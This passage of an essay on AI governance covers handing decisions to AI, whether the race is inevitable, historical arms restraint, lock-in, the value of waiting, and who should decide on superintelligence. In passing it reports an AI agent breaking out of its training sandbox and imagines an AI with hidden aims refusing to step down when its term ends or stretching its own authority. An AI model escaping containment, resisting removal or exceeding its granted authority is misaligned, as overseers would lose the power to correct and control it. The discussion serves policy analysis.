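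The AI companies may reach this point before any government does. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems, has warned about handoff inside the companies and wants governments to get a much clearer view of it soon. Companies would have to report how far they have automated the loop in which AI systems design and run experiments, then use the results to build better AI systems, which do the same. Researchers can approve every step and still lose control of these systems if they no longer understand the plans well enough to reject one. Other people might later put the same systems in charge of everything else.

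Reports would help because nobody outside can see this happening and a slow accumulation rarely looks urgent. Ball expects a series of AI emergencies, each with its own rushed response, and thinks much of AI policy will be made during them. A government that automates its cyber defence in one emergency and its hospitals in the next may have good reasons both times, but may never consider how much it has automated in total.

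People could attempt a partial handover by giving the AI authority over only one subject. A Night Watchman, for example, might deal only with weapons that could kill millions. But someone has to decide which cases count. If the AI decides, it could treat a biology course or a political party as a weapons risk, and only its own restraint would limit its authority. Supreme courts similarly rule on the limits of their own power, but legislatures can amend the constitution and new judges replace old ones. A partial handover would need a comparable check, such as a panel of people who can overrule the AI on where its authority ends.

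A time limit looks more promising. A parliament could put an AI in charge for ten years, after which its authority would lapse unless people voted to renew it. An AI that meant well would step down when its term ended, so the limit would protect people from its honest mistakes and let them change their minds. But if the AI had hidden its aims, it would not step down just because the law required it, so the limit works best against the least dangerous AIs unless people also keep the physical means to enforce it.

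Those means would include chips, power stations and weapons that the AI doesn't control, and enough people who know how to govern without it. The country with ten ministries could test whether it had them by running all ten without AI for a week every year. This would be expensive, but if the government found it too disruptive to attempt, it would know that it was no longer just delegating to the AI.

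## Can the trajectory be changed, and is it wise to try?

Many people who dislike where AI is heading also think nobody can do much about it. If they are right, it makes little practical difference whether the trajectory is good. Even if the trajectory can be changed, trying to change it could do more harm than the trajectory itself, for example by giving one government the power to decide who may own powerful computers.

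### Is the course inevitable?

Competition is the usual reason for thinking so. A company that slows down may lose customers and staff to its rivals, and a country that slows down may face an enemy with better weapons. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

Competition makes slowing down difficult, but not impossible. In September an AI agent broke out of the sealed-off system where OpenAI was training it, and the company stopped work on its strongest models for less than two weeks. Constantin quotes the company as saying that it did so "at a real competitive cost". Such a short pause is little evidence that the company could withstand a year-long one.

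Some institutions also face much less competition than others. If a car maker refuses to automate, its customers can buy from another. A benefits office can't lose its claimants to a rival, so a government that wants officials to decide claims can keep paying them to do it. The argument from competition is therefore strong for business and weapons, but weak for most public decisions.

Technological determinism is the broader view that technology develops by its own logic and societies can only adapt. This is more plausible for inventions than for their uses. Within months of the discovery of nuclear fission, physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible, so silencing one of them would not have stopped the idea. But politics led France and Germany to use the same physics differently. France now gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power, while Germany closed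 its last reactors in 2023. Consolidation and machine decision-making also depend heavily on politics, because laws can determine who owns AI and what officials may use it for.

O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which executives announce that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does. Investors then fund it, researchers join the companies building it, and governments put off regulation for fear of handicapping their own firms. Other kinds of AI research lose money and staff, so the future comes to match the prediction.

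O'Sullivan thinks this mainly benefits the companies by letting them justify enormous valuations, present themselves as humanity's protectors, and claim that a less careful rival would otherwise get there first. He interprets executives' claim that nobody can stop progress as a claim that nobody can stop them.

However, people can profit from a forecast that is true, as an umbrella seller does when the radio correctly predicts rain. O'Sullivan also argues that human-level AI has seemed a couple of decades away since the middle of the last century, but that argument is weaker now that leading forecasters have moved their dates much closer in 2026. His account of how the belief reinforces itself is stronger. If investment and policy depend on what people expect, different expectations would lead to a different result, and the course isn't inevitable.

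Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, find similar language well beyond the companies. They compared texts by people who fear AI will cause human extinction, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, and critics of its present harms, and concluded that all three groups treat the technology's path as fixed. Their own evidence only partly supports this, because two of the organizations in it take positions that assume the path can change. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which fears extinction, calls for an international effort to halt AI or regulate it strictly. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which studies present harms, holds that people can refuse harmful systems.

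In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on people's choices. Yet he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, so he must think that one company can stop, but he apparently doubts that everyone else would.

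### Where restraint worked and where it failed

In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to restrict the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and they have since phased out about 99% of them. It helped that few companies made the chemicals, that substitutes were being developed, and that countries in the agreement limited trade with those outside it. Many countries banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has shown that they cloned a baby. Countries gave up little by banning it, because a cloned baby offers no military advantage and little profit.

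Nuclear weapons do offer a military advantage, but they have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Only nine have them today. Inspections, alliances and the difficulty of making bomb fuel in secret all helped limit their spread. But the main treaty let five countries keep their weapons while the other members promised not to acquire any, so it limited the technology partly by concentrating it in a few countries.

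Other attempts failed. In 1899 Germany and other powers promised not to use projectiles designed to spread poison gas. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, which let it claim it had kept its promise. Britain was using gas within months. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, much of it disguised as ordinary medical research. In 1949 a committee of scientists advised the United States not to develop the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead, largely because he feared that the Soviet Union would build one.

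An attempt to slow AI development failed in 2023. In March, thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No major laboratory did, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, founded a rival AI company that year.

Restraint has generally lasted where cheating was easy to see or brought little benefit. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres with chips from a few suppliers, so inspectors could probably detect it. A copy of a finished model on somebody's computer would be much harder to find. Limits on training would therefore resemble nuclear arms control, while limits on using existing models would be harder to verify, like the ban on biological weapons. The rewards for cheating could also be larger than for any earlier technology.

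### Acting before the effects are known

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many businesses and habits depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

American filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923, and public health experts warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s. Car makers and refineries still came to rely on the fuel, and Algeria, the last country to stop selling it for cars, did so only in 2021. Sometimes people know enough to act in time, but the companies that profit persuade governments to carry on.

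AI could make the dilemma worse by giving people less time to learn its effects before they depend on it. If AI agents' time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks they can handle will become about a hundred times longer in the two years a law might take to pass. A ministry that dismisses the staff who did its work by hand can't easily go back to working that way.

Collingridge advised people to rely less on prediction and to prefer technologies whose mistakes they can find quickly and correct easily. A benefits office could do this by automating one region first, keeping its trained staff, and putting an end date in the software contract. This approach would help with errors that appear within months, but not with mistakes that nobody can reverse, such as publishing the weights of a model that can design deadly viruses.

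### Could AI make a mistake permanent?

Lock-in is a state of affairs that the people living in it can no longer change. MacAskill examines the danger in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), arguing against the view that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything done today will "wash out" over the long run. He prefers the term "path-dependence", partly because a ruler might be able to change a regime but never want to, which would be no better for the ruler's subjects.

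MacAskill thinks regimes have kept changing partly because rulers die, can't choose what the next generation believes, and can't make institutions carry out their wishes after their death. AI could remove all of these limits. A dominant power that wanted its constitution to last for ever could train an AI to enforce it, give the AI command of the police and the army, and store copies in many places. If later versions began to drift, the original could be used to check them and settle disputes about what the constitution meant.

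The ruler might also never die. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo and the army with copies of himself. A regime could design its citizens to approve of it and would then hardly need secret police. The outside shocks that used to bring regimes down could become rarer if one power dominated all the others or if people had already made nearly every important invention.

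A government wouldn't need all these technologies at the start. It might entrench itself for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and use those twenty to secure forty more, a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Whether the government keeps power depends on how its risk of losing it changes from one stage to the next. If the risk stays at 10% per stage, the chance of surviving ten stages, or about 10,000 years, is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and the government will almost certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that the government never falls is about 81%.

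It is far from certain that the risk would keep falling. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles. Friction makes the ball settle, but it isn't obvious what would slow political change in the same way. MacAskill's answer relies mostly on technologies that don't exist yet, and rulers have often misjudged how new technology would affect them.

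An AI that enforced a constitution would also have to interpret it. The US Constitution of 1787 doesn't settle whether an uploaded mind is a person, so even a perfectly faithful AI would have to make new law, and the regime might change a good deal while the text stayed the same. But lock-in could still preserve terrible mistakes. If an AI had enforced the 1787 text and allowed no amendments, Americans could not have changed their constitution to abolish slavery.

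MacAskill isn't confident that lock-in will happen, but he expects this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be. If he is right, that is a reason to act before someone else locks in the future. MacAskill notes that people may even think it reckless not to lock in their own values, in case fascists take over later. But fascists can reason the same way, and an attempt to prevent a bad lock-in could easily become a bad lock-in itself.

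### What waiting is worth

If a mistake might be permanent, it can be worth paying to learn more before committing. Suppose a course has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Committing to it now is worth:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Suppose people can instead wait, at a cost of 1, and learn which it is. They then take the good course and decline the bad one, so waiting is worth:

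0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 − 1 = 5

Waiting scores 3 higher because it keeps the choice open. It avoids an expected loss of 4, so it remains the better option as long as waiting itself loses less than 4. The table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

| What changes | Committing now | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 5 |
| The information is right only 80% of the time | 2 | 3 |
| The information is right only 60% of the time | 2 | 1 |
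| Waiting costs 5 instead of 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Waiting costs 5, but only if the course was good | 2 | 3 |
| There is a 50% chance that a rival takes the same gamble first | 2 | 3 |
| There is a 50% chance that a careless rival goes first, with a 30% chance of a good result | 2 | 0 |

Information that is right 60% of the time is useless here, because even after a warning the course is as likely to be good as bad. People would accept the drawbacks of waiting without becoming better able to decide.

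Supporters of faster progress often point to patients who will die before a cure arrives, and counting those deaths could easily make the harm from waiting 5 instead of 1. But delay harms those patients only if the technology would have saved them, and it might have turned out badly instead, so waiting can still be better even when some people die because of it.

A rival weakens the case for waiting most if it is more reckless. Amodei relies on something like the last line of the table when he rejects a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first. With a rival that reckless, waiting is better only if the rival has less than a 30% chance of going first, compared with 75% if it would take the same gamble.

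For waiting to be worthwhile, people also have to learn something from it. If a technology's effects appear only when people use it, they could know no more after ten years of waiting than they did before. A small trial might do better. If a tenth of the country tries the course and it turns out badly, the loss is 1 instead of 10. After subtracting the same 1 for delay, the trial is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 − 1 = 4.6, which is nearly as good as waiting for perfect information. But this works only if people can stop the trial and its results hold for the whole country.

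### What to steer toward

People who want to change course also need some idea of where to go. In Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (January 2026), MacAskill makes a fuller case for viatopia, his name for a society that can steer itself well. He compares aiming for viatopia to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go.

Utopians design an ideal society and try to build it. MacAskill thinks they have a bad record, because every generation has been confident about its ideal and later generations have found obvious faults in it. Supporters of what the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" solve the most urgent problem, then the next. After Robodebt, for example, they might correct the rule about averaging income without asking what government should look like in 2100. Someone aiming for viatopia would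 also ask whether claimants and voters could still change the system later.

Piecemeal repair has the great advantage that people don't need to agree about the distant future. MacAskill objects that superintelligence would bring many huge problems at once, and people would need some way to rank them. A series of short-term gains could also lead to a bad place, just as someone who always walks uphill may end up at the top of a small hill.

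MacAskill lists things that would help a society whatever its aims, instead of offering a blueprint. They include wealth, scientific knowledge, very little risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He also wants to keep many futures possible and to organise public debate so that better arguments win over time. He calls the list provisional.

Critics can fairly say that this only postpones the choice. MacAskill argues that piecemeal repair can't settle some questions, such as whether to speed AI up to find cures or slow it down for safety. Viatopia doesn't settle that question either, since wealth and low risk are both on his list. One commenter on the essay doubts that there is any "we" that could agree on something so important. Another asks whether an aligned superintelligence wouldn't answer such questions better than people do.

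Postponing a choice is sometimes wise, as when a teenager stays at school without knowing what job she wants. Aiming for viatopia also rules out some outcomes, such as a dictatorship that nobody can end. But the idea isn't neutral, since a religious community that believes it already knows how people should live may see little value in more debate. MacAskill also wants the arrangement to be hard to overturn, which is a mild form of lock-in.

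His formal definition is looser than his description. A society counts as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. On the scale he and Moorhouse use elsewhere, extinction is worth 0, so a society with a 50% chance of the best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction would just qualify, though few people would say it was well placed to choose.

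### The tools on offer

Amodei's November proposals would mainly slow the automation of AI research. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the release, or even the training, of a model that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. A company would also have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.

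Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and that of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months, if it began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement. Anthropic's voluntary experiment with a 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four if it continued throughout. These are middle estimates from a model with wide uncertainty.

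Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks people need many years to learn how to make superintelligence safe, which is far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development but go as slowly as possible without losing.

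A waiting period might slightly reduce consolidation, because the leading company couldn't immediately use its best model to pull further ahead. The power to block models is more dangerous, since an official who can forbid one company's model can also favour another's. Amodei wants a clear administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. He would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness and let states pass stricter laws, which would leave some power with courts and state legislatures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both points. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, so rules that preserved the current ranking would benefit it.

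Altman and Brockman's limits also affect automation, and they would make an eventual handover less likely by restricting how far AI surpasses people. Constantin reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is, on average, as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. But two models with the same score can have very different abilities, for example if one has had more training in using tools.

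The proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, called the OpenAI post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because a duty to prove that safeguards work could be strict if somebody independent judged the proof. If the leading companies judged it themselves, they could use the agreement to keep newcomers out, which would weaken the competition that OpenAI says helps prevent a concentration of power.

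The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support work on international tools for setting the pace of AI development, so that society has "the option to buy time", but they did not ask for a slowdown. Good inspections would also make it harder for a rival to move first in secret. Like Amodei's proposals, these tools would act on the automation of AI research. They would spread power if countries could inspect one another, but concentrate it if one country could switch off everyone else's chips.

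Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, a 2018 European Union law, kept people's right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by machine. There are exceptions for some contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily, so a company can't always avoid the rule by having a clerk sign the result.

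Article 22 gives rights to individuals, so it is unlikely to concentrate power, but it is also narrow. It can help someone whose loan application a machine rejects, but it wouldn't apply if a machine wrote the national budget, and it doesn't affect who owns the machine. Governments could also reserve some decisions for people. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though they did not sign a treaty.

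Buterin would rather change which technologies people build. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that the direction of technological progress matters as well as its speed, and that the pursuit of profit won't automatically lead in a good direction. He calls his approach "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which he explains in *d/acc* (2025) as speeding up technology while concentrating on kinds that are better for defence than for causing harm. Examples would include air filters that stop infections from spreading and software with fewer security holes. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also favours splitting up model weights, presumably so that no single holder could run a model alone.

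Defensive technology mainly counters the consolidation of power, because people who can protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. A country can also start developing it without waiting for its rivals to agree. But defensive technology doesn't slow AI research, and some of it also helps attackers, since a program that finds security holes for a bank can find the same holes for a thief. Very strong defences could also contribute to lock-in. MacAskill warns that if defence became much easier than attack everywhere, the existing division of power could last indefinitely, protecting dictatorships as well as democracies.

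## Who should make the judgement?

It matters who decides how strict any limit on AI should be, because people who agree about the risks can reasonably want either a 90-day wait or a fifty-year ban.

### The argument from consent

Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of talking about democracy while deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent. The argument behind that charge has four steps:

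1. People are entitled to a say in whether others expose them to a grave and lasting change.
2. Building superintelligence exposes everyone to such a change.
3. Most people have had no such say.
4. Therefore, the companies building it lack the authority to do so.

The companies supply some of the evidence for the second step. Görgen reports that Anthropic devoted about 80 of the 261 pages of its share prospectus to risk factors, including possible catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. An investor who reads this can choose not to buy the shares, but a farmer in Bolivia faces the same danger without being given any choice.

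A say has to mean a fair share in a collective decision, such as a vote for the legislature that makes it. It can't mean a veto, because one objector among 8.3 billion people could then block anything, including a ban on superintelligence. A defender of the companies could answer that legislatures have had their chance, and that people in a free country may do whatever the law doesn't forbid. That would be a good answer if legislatures had considered the matter and chosen to permit it. But Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the US Congress is at an impasse over AI, so its inaction doesn't amount to a choice to permit it.

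People have voted on some technologies. In 1978 Austrians decided, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. A common objection is that nobody voted on electricity or the internet, but AI companies, unlike the makers of light bulbs, have warned investors that their product might end humanity. Still, the first step needs a threshold, since a country that voted on every invention would have few of them. The threshold for AI is hard to set because companies improve their models a little at a time, and no single improvement may seem grave enough for a vote. A legislature would have to choose a point it could measure, such as the full automation of AI research, and vote before anyone reached it.

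The argument also applies to a ban. A woman with a disease that AI might have cured never agreed to wait. A later parliament can lift a ban, whereas superintelligence may be impossible to undo, but lifting the ban won't help her if she has already died.

People who aren't born yet may be most of those affected, but they can't vote. This is a reason for the living to act as their trustees and avoid choices that later generations couldn't reverse. It isn't a reason to prefer companies to voters, because unborn people have no say in a company's decisions either.

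It can also be unclear who counts as affected. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that who is affected by a decision depends on what is decided, so nobody can list the voters beforehand. He concluded that, in principle, everyone who might be affected should have a vote, which in practice would mean nearly everyone voting on nearly everything. That seems absurd for a town's parking rules but is close to the obvious answer for superintelligence. Hard cases would remain, such as children, animals and any AI systems that can suffer.

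Despite these objections, the argument still supports the modest conclusion that the public has a claim to a share in the decision. It doesn't establish whether people should exercise that share through a referendum, a parliament or a treaty.

### Himmelreich's case against wider participation

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI. In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, which first appeared in 2022, he gives five reasons:

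- Binding decisions need democratic legitimacy, but much of what people do with AI isn't of that kind.
- Elected governments already regulate technology, so further participation would partly duplicate their work.
- Participation uses up time and money, which is unfair to people who have little of either.
- The public has moral blind spots and may overlook important problems.
- Participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that prompt the demand for it.

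Himmelreich isn't defending rule by companies. He wants to make the agencies and officials who already govern more democratic.

Work by other philosophers could support a reply. Merel Noorman and Tsjalling Swierstra argued in 2023 that when AI helps to run an energy network or decide who gets a fine, the results bind citizens whether they like it or not. In *Democratising AI*, from the same year, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues distinguished four meanings of the phrase: wider use of AI, wider involvement in building it, wider sharing of the profits, and wider influence over how society governs it. An objection to one of these may not apply to the others.

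Himmelreich's first reason is strong for a photo filter but weak for superintelligence, which could affect people who never chose to use it. His third is a good argument against asking millions of people to comment on a model's design, but a single vote on whether to build something takes each person little time. The argument from consent also doesn't require mass participation. Someone could accept all five of his reasons and still hold that an elected legislature should decide whether companies may build superintelligence.

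### Companies and experts

Companies know the most about their systems and can act fastest. When a model behaves dangerously, an engineer can shut it down before any minister hears of it. Their main fault as judges is that they profit from one of the answers. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

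Some companies have asked the public for advice, but Lovely objects that they ask people how to adjust AI and never whether to build it. He compares the results to market research, because the companies decide whether to use them. He also asks readers to imagine an entrepreneur who had developed the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having some say in their use.

Lovely's main target is Amodei, who discussed joint oversight by democratic governments in a CBS interview in September. Asked whether he would give the technology up to the government, Amodei replied, "To the right combination of governments," arguing that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He was less sure about handing over the company itself.

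Amodei's worry about a single government is reasonable, but his company keeps deciding while the governments organise themselves. His November plan would let the government block the training of a dangerous model, so Lovely overstates the case a little when he writes that nothing Amodei has said about democracy addresses the objection. But officials would use this power on one model at a time, and the public would still not have decided whether anyone should be trying to build superintelligence.

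Lovely's charge also damages the idea that the exercises are democratic more than it damages the exercises themselves. If a thousand people told Anthropic to stop building AI and it obeyed, its rivals would carry on, so only a body with power over all the companies can usefully ask the public whether to build it.

Independent experts seem better placed than companies to judge, because they understand the technology and don't need to profit from it. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 48% of Americans surveyed put independent experts among the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, more than chose any other body. But an engineer who can estimate the risk of a disaster at 3% has no special knowledge of whether people should accept that risk in return for cures. Governments usually divide the work.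 A legislature decides how safe a drug must be, and experts judge whether a particular drug meets the standard. This is harder with AI, because experts disagree widely about the danger and many of the best informed work for the companies.

### One government or several

National governments have the strongest legal claim to decide. They can make rules that bind every company in their territory, and voters can remove democratic ones. But each government answers only to its own people. Americans are about 4% of humanity, so if the American government allowed superintelligence, the other 96% would be exposed to its risks without having had a vote.

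A government in a race also has a reason to discount foreigners' interests. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that on 29 September President Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI. The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he didn't want to cooperate too much: "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" American voters don't seem to have given either party a mandate on AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey in which 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither could do a good job.

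A group of democracies could restrain each member's selfishness and still act faster than the whole world. The closest thing to this so far is Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed on 9 November. They promised a common framework for testing frontier models, a public store of non-sensitive test results, and protected channels for whistleblowers. The developers among them also promised to be able to shut down their own models, even during training.

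The list of signatories shows how hard it is to form such a group. Bahrain signed, though it is a monarchy whose king appoints the government. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed, but the United States did not. The nine countries that signed have about 340 million people in total, roughly as many as the United States. The declaration contains no penalties, and it starts from a "shared interest" in building advanced AI, so it doesn't address whether to build it at all. A larger and stricter group could do better, but it would still be deciding for people in every other country.

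### The world's public

If everyone is exposed to the risk, the argument from consent most strongly supports letting the world's public decide. The main problem is that the public has no institution through which to do so. A referendum would mean little in a country where the government jails people for campaigning against its position. Even a free worldwide vote could expose a small nation to a risk that nearly all its citizens had rejected.

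A global assembly chosen by lottery would avoid some of these problems. If it had 1,000 members drawn in proportion to population, about 350 would come from India and China and about 40 from the United States. Members could question experts for months, which voters in a referendum rarely do, and a hostile government would find it harder to control them if they met abroad. But somebody would have to choose the experts, write the question and run the lottery in countries that didn't want one. No government would have to obey the result, and Americans might well resent it. Only 21% of Americans surveyed by Navigator Research put an international organisation among their three choices, the same share as for AI companies.

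### A machine that works out what people would want

In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed having an AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", an idea he called "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would predict how each person's wishes would change under these conditions and with more time spent growing up together. It would act on the resulting wishes where they agreed and hold back where they conflicted.

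The proposal's main attraction is that it wouldn't make today's moral mistakes permanent. A machine built in 1750 to satisfy Europeans' stated wishes might have protected slavery for ever, whereas one built to satisfy the wishes they would have had after hearing from the enslaved might have ended it.

But Lechterman notes that many people might still prefer to dominate or abuse others after reflection. The result could also depend on choices somebody has to make beforehand, such as which arguments the imagined people hear first and how much wiser they become. Programmers who made those choices would have a great deal of hidden power.

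Nor do perfectly known wishes always add up to an answer. Suppose reflection leaves humanity in three equal groups:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Villages | Cities | Space settlements |
| Group B | Cities | Space settlements | Villages |
| Group C | Space settlements | Villages | Cities |

If two thirds of people prefer villages to cities, two thirds prefer cities to space settlements, and two thirds prefer space settlements to villages, then whichever the machine chose, two thirds would prefer something else. Yudkowsky's machine would not choose in such a case, which is sensible, but people would still have to decide for themselves.

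The main fault is that an AI that overrode people's actual wishes in favour of those of their improved selves would be acting without their consent. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious man because he would agree if he were awake, but not on a conscious man who refuses, even if she is sure that a wiser version of him would agree. People also couldn't check the AI's prediction by asking their improved selves. Using the AI as an adviser would avoid the problem of consent, since people could hear its prediction of what they would want and then vote.

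Coherent extrapolated volition also can't settle whether to build superintelligence, because it needs a superintelligence to carry it out. Yudkowsky later described it as something to try only once people could reliably align such a system, not as a first project.

### Deciding later

Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed a "long reflection", which mainly addresses when people should decide, rather than who should. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord suggests that humanity should first reduce the risk of catastrophe to a very low level, then take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future would be best, and only afterwards do things it can't undo. Ordinary life and politics would continue in the meantime.

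Postponing the largest choices would make it less important to find the perfect judge now. A parliament may be able to forbid anyone from deciding the next million years this year, even if it isn't fit to make that decision itself. The public could also join the discussion over several generations, instead of having a week to answer a single question.

The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that the plan would need something like a world government to stop everyone from taking irreversible steps, perhaps for centuries. Its officials would gain power from the delay and might never declare the reflection finished. That danger is real, although enforcing a treaty against a few drastic acts would take much less power than controlling all change.

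People also disagree about when the long reflection should begin. If building superintelligence would be irreversible, the reflection has to start before anyone builds it, but some people think only advanced AI can make the world safe enough for a long reflection. Someone would have to decide between these views now, so the proposal reduces the number of urgent decisions but still leaves this one.

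### What public exercises have changed

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, ran the exercise that Lovely criticises. They asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose rules for an AI system and vote on one another's suggestions. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic's researchers then turned the widely supported statements into a "constitution", a list of principles for training a model. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI.

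The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by roughly half, but put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained a small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well in language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public's constitution was less biased on nine measures. The exercise showed that a company can use public input without making its product worse.

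The exercise changed little in the products people use. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from it, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution, written by its own staff with comments from outside experts. OpenAI went slightly further in 2025, when it surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and revised parts of its published rules where respondents disagreed with them. Neither company asked participants whether it should build stronger models.

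In a citizens' assembly, people chosen by lottery hear evidence and discuss it before making recommendations. Two British citizens' juries in 2019, with 36 members between them, considered whether it matters more that an AI system is accurate or that its decisions can be explained. They chose accuracy for medical diagnosis but cared more about explanations in hiring and criminal justice. Britain's data protection regulator used their conclusions in its guidance to organisations. In 2024 the Belgian government asked 60 citizens how the European Union should deal with AI, and they produced nine key messages. The Union had already agreed on the content of the AI Act, its most important law on AI, so the messages came too late to influence it.

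Taiwan has the clearest case of public advice leading to a law. In 2024 its digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people and brought 447 of them together online to discuss fraudulent advertisements, many of which used AI to imitate celebrities. Within months parliament passed a law that made platforms verify advertisers and could make those that left reported scams online pay the victims. The government asked about a narrow problem, most people wanted it solved, and the legislature could act on the answer.

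The Collective Intelligence Project also runs repeated surveys called Global Dialogues, each of which reaches about 1,000 people in some 70 countries. In 2025 it reported that participants tended to trust their chatbots more than they trusted their elected representatives or the companies that made the chatbots. The project publishes the data and uses it to design tests for AI models, but no government has to respond.

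Public participation has so far changed some rules about how AI behaves or how people may use it, but none of these exercises gave participants the power to decide whether a company could train its next model.

### What polls can settle

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against dangerous uses of technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its more than 71,000 signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included five Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*.

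Keeping the two conditions separate makes sense because experts are better judges of whether a system is safe, while the public has a better claim to decide whether to accept it. But the statement doesn't specify whose support counts or how to measure it. Support from a majority of Americans might be enough, or every country might need to hold a vote.

The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025), a survey released with the statement, reports that only 5% of respondents supported the present course of fast, unregulated development. American polls in autumn 2026 also found wide unease. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes one of these polls, by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette.

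| Poll | Who answered | What they were asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 30% never; 34% only once it is shown to be safe and controllable |
| Bryson Gillette, reported by Mousicos | 1,000 registered US voters, September 2026 | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% opposed |
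| AP-NORC, reported by Labow | 2,140 US adults, September 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast; 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, September 2026 | Which of four courses AI companies should take | 30% stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems; 47% slow down |

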